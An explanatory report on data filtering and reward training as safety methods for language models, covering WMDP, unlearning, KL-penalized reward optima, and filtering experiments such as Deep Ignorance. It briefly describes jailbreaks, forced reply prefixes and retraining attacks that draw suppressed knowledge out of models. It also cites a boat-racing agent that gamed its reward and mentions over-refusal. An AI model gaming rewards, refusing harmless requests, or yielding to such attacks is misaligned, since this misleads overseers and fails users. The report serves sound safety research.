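# Filtering Training Data and Shaping Rewards to Make Language Models Safer

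## How training gives a language model knowledge and habits

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Companies turn these networks into assistants that answer questions and write code, and try to keep the assistants from producing content such as instructions for weapons, insults or help with crimes. The two main methods are data filtering, in which developers remove text from the data before the model learns from it, and reward shaping, in which they design a reward that gives safe answers higher scores in later training. The term "reward shaping" is used loosely when applied to language models.

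When an assistant declines to explain how a dangerous pathogen spreads, the model may have none of the relevant information, or it may have all of it along with a trained habit of declining. The user sees the same refusal in both cases. If someone tries harder to get an answer, a clever prompt or a little retraining can break the habit, but missing information has to come from another source. The central question about filtering and rewards is which of these two conditions each of them produces.

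### Pretraining, and what a filter changes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network works through a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and at every position assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the measure of error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next:

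loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Measles spreads through the air," and early in training the network gives "air" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words. The loss is then about 3.9 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, would change the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes "air" slightly more likely the next time those words appear.

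The training text doesn't need human labels, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. The model's weights come to encode facts because facts help it predict that word. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a network learning from a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own* that the next words should be "Virginia Woolf". The network has no table of facts that an engineer could open and edit, which is a large part of why removing a fact after training is hard.

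A filter acts before training. If a developer drops the document with the measles sentence, the training program never computes a loss on it, so no gradient from that document changes the weights. The network misses one lesson but gets no signal that the subject is off limits. It may still learn the same fact from another document that states it, or from enough text about similar viruses to make "air" a good guess. The filter also removes any harmless material in the dropped document. Mistakes are hard to correct because pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks.

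### Example answers, rewards, and what they change

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about treaties and calendars. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact but present it differently.

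Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually begins with example answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good reply, and continue training on the pairs with the same next-token loss. Further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text is called fine-tuning. The question "How does measles spread?" might be paired with a short correct reply. A question about making a pathogen spread better might be paired with a polite refusal, and the gradient then makes the words of the refusal more likely after similar questions. This step does not target the network's ability to predict the next line of a virology paper.

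In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of a written reply. It generates several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates each one, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scorer is often a second network, called a reward model, that developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Jurafsky and Martin give an example pair for a question about how to embezzle money. The preferred answer is a refusal that describes embezzlement as a felony, and the rejected one begins an explanation of fake expense reports. Lambert stresses that example answers train the model token by token, while a reward applies to the whole response and can also teach the model what to avoid. Most recipes add a penalty for drifting far from the reference model, which is the model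 as it was before reward training.

A filter changes which text produces gradients, and a reward changes which of the model's own answers become more likely. The reward can penalise a correct account of how a pathogen spreads only if the model generates one during training. The update then makes that account less likely in reply to that kind of prompt. Only experiments can show how far the change reaches into the rest of the network and whether it affects the stored information at all.

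Post-training can teach a language model skills as well as habits. A 2023 paper, *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training the habits. Lambert calls that hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning can train a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks post-training draws out abilities already latent in the pretrained model, and he expects even this to hold only for light post-training. DeepSeek's R1 used about 147,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the model beneath it, and the developers of the most advanced models have since spent a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning. For specific facts about pathogens, it is still a fair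 starting point to assume that the knowledge comes from pretraining, since rewarding good answers doesn't supply facts about virology.

### Knowledge, propensity and default behaviour

Knowledge here means information stored in a model's weights that lets it answer without being given the source material. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by their origin. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a model can be rude, or willing to help a criminal, without any precise knowledge. Default behaviour is what a model does in response to ordinary requests, even if it could act differently under pressure or after retraining.

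Refusal is a default behaviour, and a model may refuse whether or not its weights hold the relevant knowledge. Training on refusals ties them to features of the question, so a model may decline to discuss a virus even when its weights hold almost no information about it. It may also decline harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, a fault called over-refusal. A model that lacks the information but has no tendency to refuse may give a fluent, wrong answer. In a post accompanying its study *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtered models, points out that a would-be bomb-maker gains little from a model that holds no information about bombs, however readily it complies.

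Filtering is not the only attempt to get rid of knowledge itself. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. The idea began as a response to privacy law, where the aim was to erase particular records, and researchers later extended it to whole subjects. Someone then has to specify a forget domain, the subject the model should not know, and a retain domain, the subjects it should still know. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, write the training objective as a sum:

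total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss pushes the network's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern. The retain loss keeps its activity on ordinary text close to the original, and α sets the balance between the two losses. For biology, the forget data are research papers from the PubMed database, and the retain data are general encyclopedia text. An unlearning method can fail by removing too much, such as basic virology along with the dangerous kind. It can also fail by merely hiding the knowledge it was meant to remove, as refusal training does.

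### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, asks about topics close to the dangerous material, because researchers cannot publish questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon. Li and colleagues collected questions on the material's precursors, neighbours and components, had at least two experts check each one, and removed those that specialists considered sensitive. The work cost more than $200,000. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, lists these as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

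Every question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right on average, which is the baseline for judging any score. On the biology part, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.2 percentage points, so 27% is hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50% on average, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model knows half the answers. A score far below 25% would be odd, because a model can consistently avoid the right option only if something in it distinguishes that option from the others.

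Some questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives the correct answer to 46% of the biology questions. They then showed three language models the options without the questions, and all three chose the correct option for 405 questions. Removing those leaves 868 questions that are harder to guess.

Their other remedy is cloze (fill-in) scoring, in which the prompt contains the question but no options. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for length because longer answers would otherwise look less probable, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. The model can no longer compare the options, which removes many of the shortcuts. Random guessing would still score 25%. Questions with options such as "all of the above" make no sense in this form, and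 removing them leaves 1,076.

Even a perfectly accurate WMDP score would measure only part of the danger. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine facts into the steps a weapon requires. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. That inference fails if training has only disrupted how the model answers such questions, without removing the knowledge.

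A safeguard that ruined the model would also produce low scores on the forget domain, so researchers test the retain domain as well. They usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the non-biological subjects, which is sensible because damage is most likely in the subjects closest to the forget domain.

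### Four tests of what a model still knows

An evaluator can test a model's knowledge by asking it questions directly, without source material, as in a closed-book exam. A model can refuse to answer in conversation, but not on the multiple-choice test Li and colleagues use. They compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the most probable letter as its answer. A model that refuses every such question from a user can therefore still score well. Scores clearly above chance are good evidence of knowledge if the questions have no shortcuts, but scores at chance are much weaker evidence of its absence because they cover only one way of asking.

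An evaluator can test what a model knows by changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone. O'Brien and colleagues put sixteen other questions, with their answers, before the one they want answered. Jurafsky and Martin note that such examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and that even examples with wrong answers can help. If the score jumps, the information was most likely already in the weights, although examples from the same subject may carry a few hints. An evaluator can also use hostile prompts, or jailbreaks, which aim to defeat the model's habit of refusing. People write some of these, and programs find others by searching for strings of tokens that make a forbidden answer likely. A jailbreak that draws out a correct answer shows that the information was in the weights. A better attack might succeed where one has failed, so these tests can only put a lower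 bound on what a determined attacker could get.

In a retraining test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model and records how much data or computing it takes to restore the suppressed ability. O'Brien and colleagues train for up to 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers about the suppressed subject, and measure WMDP scores along the way.

This result needs careful interpretation, because fine-tuning on those papers can give the model new knowledge as well as uncover what it already had. With enough of them, any capable model would learn the subject from nothing. The important measure is how quickly the score rises, ideally compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. Their second version of the test reduces this problem by fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, which contains little information about bioweapons. If the score recovers anyway, the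 knowledge must have been there already.

How much this test matters depends on who holds the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot see who uses it, stop anyone from retraining it, or take it back. A closed model stays on the company's servers behind an interface, where the company can monitor use, block some requests and withdraw the model. Outsiders can retrain a closed model only if the company sells that service. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone who holds the weights to undo a safeguard. For open-weight models, it matters at least as much as how the model behaves at release. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to retrain, so fewer people could do it.

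In an open-book test, the prompt contains a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. These were questions that an expert could answer unaided, that a layperson would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer with it. They asked each question with and without the abstract.

An open-book test measures whether a model can use dangerous material once it has it, as an assistant does when it searches the web. EleutherAI compares the set-up to a search tool that always finds the right page. A good score is no evidence that the knowledge is in the model's weights, since a model that knew nothing of the subject could get the same score by reading. If a model fails with the answer in front of it, its training has impaired its ability to work with the subject, which is different from removing knowledge.

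## What theory says each method can guarantee

The tests above measure one trained model at a time, but some properties of rewards and filters follow from their definitions and hold for any model that meets the assumptions. The best-known result for rewards is about reward shaping in its original, strict sense.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning theory describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy collects the most reward on average over a run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy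 is the model. Nearly all developers set γ to 1, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the reply.

A single reward at the end gives a learner little guidance, so designers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress. These can backfire. In a boat-racing game that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area collecting the same items instead of finishing the race.

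Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 1 and a run passes through states with potentials 0, 3 and 5, then reaches an end state with potential 0. The extra rewards are +3, +2 and −5, which add up to zero. Likewise, a boat that circled back to where it began would earn no net extra reward from the lap. With or without discounting, the potentials in the middle of a run cancel, and the total is always −Φ(starting state). The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and the whole ranking of policies stays the same too, as Müller and Kudenko (2025)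 note.

The extra term can still change how fast the agent learns. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the only reward is a penalty for crashing. If the potential falls as the pole leans, the agent quickly gets evidence that tipping is bad. A badly chosen potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

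Suppose a developer tries to make a language model safer with a potential of −1 for every unfinished reply that contains weapon instructions and 0 for every other state. The model loses a point when it starts on the instructions and gets the point back when the reply ends. If the harmful answer scored best before the change, it still scores best. A safety reward has to change which answer scores best. A term of this kind can't do that, and the theorem doesn't cover the terms that can. Yang and colleagues use the name "reward shaping" for added rewards for length, format and style, and warn that each one gives the model another thing to exploit.

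### The optimum of reward training with a drift penalty

Theory can also describe the end point of the reward training that developers actually use, in which a penalty discourages drift from the reference model. For one prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer, r is its reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

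To find the best π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, which requires r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that it gives the only maximum.

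Suppose the reference model responds to a dangerous question with a harmful answer 60% of the time, a safe alternative 30% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. The scorer gives these responses rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. At β = 0.2, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(5) ≈ 148 and exp(2.5) ≈ 12. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the fourth column of the table.

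| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60% | 0 | 1.3% | about 4 in a billion |
| Safe alternative | 30% | 1 | 96.1% | 99.998% |
| Refusal | 10% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.0015% |

The probability of the harmful answer never reaches zero. At β = 0.2, someone who asked a hundred times would have about a 73% chance of getting it at least once. At β = 0.05, they would need some 240 million attempts on average, which for most purposes amounts to never. The strength of the suppression depends on the gap in reward divided by β. In the log-odds form of the rule in *Bayesian Language Decision* (2026), the new log-odds between two answers equal the old log-odds plus this scaled gap.

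A small β also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. Suppose one percentage point of the harmful 60% is an answer disguised as, say, a story, and the scorer wrongly gives it 1.1. Its share rises to about 5% at β = 0.2 and to about 20% at β = 0.05, the setting that nearly eliminated the plain harmful answer.

The formula shows that rewards can make harmful answers rare without removing the knowledge behind them. If the harmful 60% consists of 45 points of correct instructions and 15 points of garbled ones, both with a reward of 0, then at β = 0.2 they end at about 0.97% and 0.32%, which is still three to one. When the ideal trained model does give a harmful answer, that answer is exactly as likely to be correct as a harmful answer from the reference model. The proportions stay the same because the objective does not reward forgetting.

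A similar result holds for an attacker who can force the first words of the reply. If every continuation of those words has the same reward, the ideal model continues exactly as the reference model would. In practice, some continuations stop and refuse, and a scorer that rates these higher makes them more likely. This gives some protection, but again by reweighting continuations the reference model could already produce.

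*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. But language models give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in principle a large enough reward could make any answer common. At β = 0.2, an answer with a prior probability of one in a trillion would need a reward about 5.5 higher than that of a near-certain one to become equally likely.

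### Where real training departs from the optimum

No developer reaches this optimum exactly. The usual algorithms maximise approximations to the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. They also stop after a limited number of steps and train on a limited number of sampled answers, so a harmful answer that never comes up in training never gets a low score. There may also be no setting of the network's weights that produces the ideal distribution, in which case training can at best come close to it.

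The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes a harmful answer rarer after one question also changes the model's behaviour on questions outside the training set, in ways the formula does not predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models fine-tuned to give bird names from the 19th century behaved in general as if they were living in that century. Other models, fine-tuned on insecure code, misbehaved in areas unrelated to code. These experiments used example answers instead of rewards, but both kinds of training change shared weights.

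The formula shows that a model can satisfy the objective perfectly while keeping all the information it had stored. It does not prove that reward training leaves that information intact, since a real training run could damage it as a side effect. A real run could also produce a model that fails to refuse some unusual prompts.

### What exclusion guarantees

Filtering guarantees that a model's weights contain no information about the removed documents beyond what the remaining text already provides. Training computes the weights from only the remaining documents and some randomness, so rewriting every removed document would leave the weights unchanged. Reward training cannot guarantee this because it starts with a model that has already learned from those documents.

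Filtering's guarantee holds only if the removed text also stays out of post-training and the data for any reward model that later scores the model's answers. The filter must also catch copies of that text, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

Even a perfect filter guarantees only that the model has not learned from the removed documents. Whether the model can still infer a fact in them depends on how much the remaining text reveals about it. If a laboratory's six-digit door code appears only in removed documents, and no other text bears on it, no training method can give the model better than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. But if the filter removes every document on how measles spreads, text about similar viruses may still be enough for a good guess.

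### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed early on that language models can do this kind of inference during training. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned with censoring dangerous knowledge, and asked whether a model could recover a removed fact from hints spread over many documents.

In their best-known task, the researchers gave five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. Each training run used 25,225 statements, about 5,000 per city, and no single statement was enough to identify a city. The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average, with none of the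 statements in the prompt and no written reasoning. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

Four other tasks tested the same ability with different material. Models that saw only pairs of inputs and outputs could often write out the function that connected them. Models that saw only single coin tosses could learn the coin's bias, and the researchers could tell a model trained on a 70% coin from one trained on an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases. Telling those two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the model must have pooled evidence from many training examples. Models asked to identify a mixture of two unnamed functions beat the baseline but did poorly in absolute terms. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

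The city experiment set an easier task than a filtered model would face in working out how to make a weapon. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, and only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. The experiment's training data also consisted entirely of hints, thousands of them in the same format. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it matters for safety, because that would take much more complex inferences. That judgment was about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which is a reason not to assume the judgment holds for stronger models.

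Later work found that models can make more kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to pick risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described them that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers inferences that combine facts from earlier training with patterns in later data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, but only with a great deal of training data. Recovering a laboratory procedure would presumably take several such steps, so long chains of inference look like a smaller threat to a filter than single inferences.

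### Removing facts from ordinary text

The experiments with coded cities add hints to a model's training. A more direct test of filtering is to remove a fact from ordinary text and see whether the model learns it anyway. Three groups of researchers have done this with everyday facts, such as which city is the capital of which country. They count a passage as stating the fact if it contains both names, such as Paris and France, which is called co-occurrence.

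*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers found facts that the model first got right at a certain point in pretraining, went back to just before that point, and replaced every document in the next batch that mentioned both names in the fact. After retraining, accuracy on those facts was lower but still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but it affected 17% to 44% of the documents in the batch, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for the narrower rule. Because the researchers changed only one batch, the model may have picked up part of each fact from earlier ones, so the result overstates what would survive a filter on the whole corpus.

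*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) filtered a whole corpus, though only for a model's second language. The researchers took a small model pretrained on English, trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five answer options each. Without any Persian training, the model scored a baseline of 26.0%. Training on the full Persian text raised the score to 46.6%. Removing the sentences that contained both names in a fact lowered it only to 40.0%, while removing every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject lowered it to 32.4%. Removing a similar amount of text at random, while keeping the relevant sentences, had no effect.

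Some of the remaining accuracy could have come from English, so the facts that the model got wrong in English are better evidence. On those, Persian accuracy was 32.1% with the full text and 30.1% after the narrow removal. Removing all mentions of the subject lowered it to 24.4%, about the level of the English-only model. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model was learning from documents in which the two names appeared in different sentences. If so, the narrow filter left in text that conveyed the fact, and the model needed little inference to learn it.

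*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports what at first looks like the smallest effect. The team trained small models from scratch with and without the sentences that supported a set of facts, including sentences that mentioned only one of the names if that name was not too common. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points from 18.8% on one corpus and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on English Wikipedia, where guessing would give close to zero. These net drops understate how many facts were lost. On the first corpus, the full model knew about 113 of the 601 facts, and the filtered model failed on 52 of those. On Wikipedia, the filtered model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts the full model knew. The filtered models made up much of the loss by getting other facts right, partly because a removed name was no longer a competing wrong answer. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the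 text, a model could correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

So the filter kept these models from learning 40% to 46% of the facts they would otherwise have known, which is far more than three or four points suggests. Part of the turnover in which facts the models knew may be chance, since the two models saw their data in different orders and there was only one run of each. The models may have learned some of the remaining facts from text with spellings and aliases that the filter missed. Other correct answers may be guesses, since a model that knows which cities are often the answer to a question will sometimes be right without knowing the fact.

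Experiments on grammar show more clearly that models can learn something their training text never contains. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed particular constructions from the training text and found that models still handled them well. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that teach such patterns indirectly. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated how much every training sentence had influenced the model's preference for correct examples, set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Models retrained without those sentences dropped a median of about 12 points more than models retrained without the same number of comparable random sentences. The influential sentences shared parts of the pattern's structure far more often than the random ones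 did, but they had only slightly more vocabulary in common with the test sentences, so a filter that searches for telltale words would miss most of them.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that models were less resilient when grammatical patterns were removed from their training text. In the larger models, accuracy on three of four patterns fell to chance or below. The two sets of results come from different filters and different amounts of text, so it is hard to say how much of a pattern usually survives. Grammar is also an extreme case, because almost every sentence gives some evidence of it. Details of how to handle a pathogen appear in far fewer places, and much less of the text left after filtering is relevant to them.

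The experiments with facts suggest that a developer would do better to remove a subject broadly than to remove only the sentences that state the dangerous facts. In the Persian experiment, the broad rule removed 8.5% of the text and the narrow one 0.6%, and only the broad rule brought the model close to ignorance. But removing a subject broadly also removes harmless material. Even a model that has learned nothing about a subject may learn it quickly later. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

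## Experiments that removed whole documents

Researchers can remove an everyday fact from a training corpus by searching for a pair of names, such as Paris and France, but knowledge about weapons has no such marker. To remove it, a developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents with a program that makes mistakes, then pretrain a model from scratch to find out whether the sorting worked. Two groups published experiments of this kind in August 2025. One was at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other was a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

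### Why rare documents are hard to filter

A classifier gives each document a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. When harmful documents are rare, even a classifier that seems accurate can remove mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and 1% of them, or 10,000, are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest removes 9,500 harmful documents and misses 500. It also removes 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless documents, so about five of every six documents it removes are harmless.

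Raising the threshold removes fewer harmless documents but misses more harmful ones. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented figures to show how the tradeoff might look.

| Threshold | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,900 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 198,000 |

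Lowering the filter's threshold from high to middle removes about 26 harmless documents for each extra harmful one, and lowering it from middle to low removes about 370. The ratio rises because the last harmful documents look most like harmless text.

Filters also remove more harmless text from subjects close to the one they target. A classifier for dangerous virology will seldom flag a recipe, so most of the documents it removes by mistake will be about ordinary virology and medicine. If the corpus held 60,000 harmless biology documents and they made up most of the 49,500 mistakes, the filter would remove most of the harmless biology but only 5% of the harmless text overall.

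A classifier's precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, which is 16% in the middle row. Its recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags, which is 95%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 0.28. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.95. A high F1 on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how much harmless text the classifier would remove from web data, where harmful documents are rare.

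### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six classifiers, some of them variants of one another. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of sensitive names occurred in each document. Another learned from labelled documents which words and pairs of words indicate harmful text.

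A more elaborate method used a "canary model", a language model that the researchers specialised in harmful text by fine-tuning it or by putting harmful documents in its prompt. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled the harmful ones. The researchers also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general model, to flag violations of written rules about what counts as harmful. Finally, they fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

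The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these classifiers, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came next with 0.94. The researchers used the small model for the full scan because running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

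Chen and colleagues also tested two additions to the small-model filter. Adding the list of names did not consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents it flagged. With the prompted Sonnet classifier as a second step, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions compared with no filtering, although Sonnet had ranked first by F1 in the classifier test. The team suggests that real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones, and that labelled examples convey a subtle idea of harm better than written rules do. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. Because the F1 ranking did not predict which filter would work, the team chose the small model alone.

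To measure the effect, the researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The drop is only 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

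share of the above-chance score that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

This way of counting is sensible, but it can make a small effect sound large. If each model either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the unfiltered one knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The drop is too big for the stated margins to explain, but the filter removed a third of a small amount of knowledge. The experiment doesn't show what the same filter would do to a model that knew most of the answers.

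The filter caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. When the researchers made the filter too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology, where one would expect the filter to make mistakes. They did not test how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by retraining or prompting, and named that as the next thing to study.

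### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

O'Brien and colleagues focused on biology and built their filter in two stages, so that a compute-intensive classifier would only process a small part of the corpus. The first stage is a word list. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to pick out specialised terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers on hazardous subjects and then check each term's relevance to biological risk. They dropped terms also common in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including names of virus families, "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". This stage flags any document that contains at least two of them.

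In the second stage, a small text classifier called ModernBERT reads the flagged documents and clears some of them. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. To cover other kinds of text found on the web, they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, news articles and exam questions, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled.

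They compared two versions of the filter with no filter. Both versions use only the word list on the main pretraining data and remove 8.42% of the documents, about 34.5 million out of 410 million. They differ in the last stage of training, when the model reads a smaller mixture with more academic papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The strong filter again removes everything that the word list flags (9.36% of the documents). The weak filter sends flagged documents to the classifier, removes 4.96%, and replaces them with documents that the classifier has cleared.

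Even a two-stage filter applied throughout would have added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The weak filter added 0.61%.

The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in tests, but its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% once the tests included web pages. More than a third of those test documents were hazardous. The proportion in the real corpus is surely far lower, so the precision there is probably much worse than 44%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure it, because that would have required labelling a large sample of the corpus, but they looked at some of the documents the weak filter removed. These included a page about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied.

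The classifier's threshold explains some of these mistakes. The weak filter removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, or roughly a 1% chance of being hazardous. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut removals in the last stage from 4.96% to 2.02%, and a filter with that setting removed 0.94% of the main pretraining documents. The researchers preferred to remove too much because their first aim was to find out whether filtering could work at all.

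### What the filtered models knew

The team trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, the team repeated a little of the data to reach that total. The models therefore differed only in their training text, so the researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the filter. They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, and used the rest of their computing budget for more filtering experiments.

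| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, fill-in scoring | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
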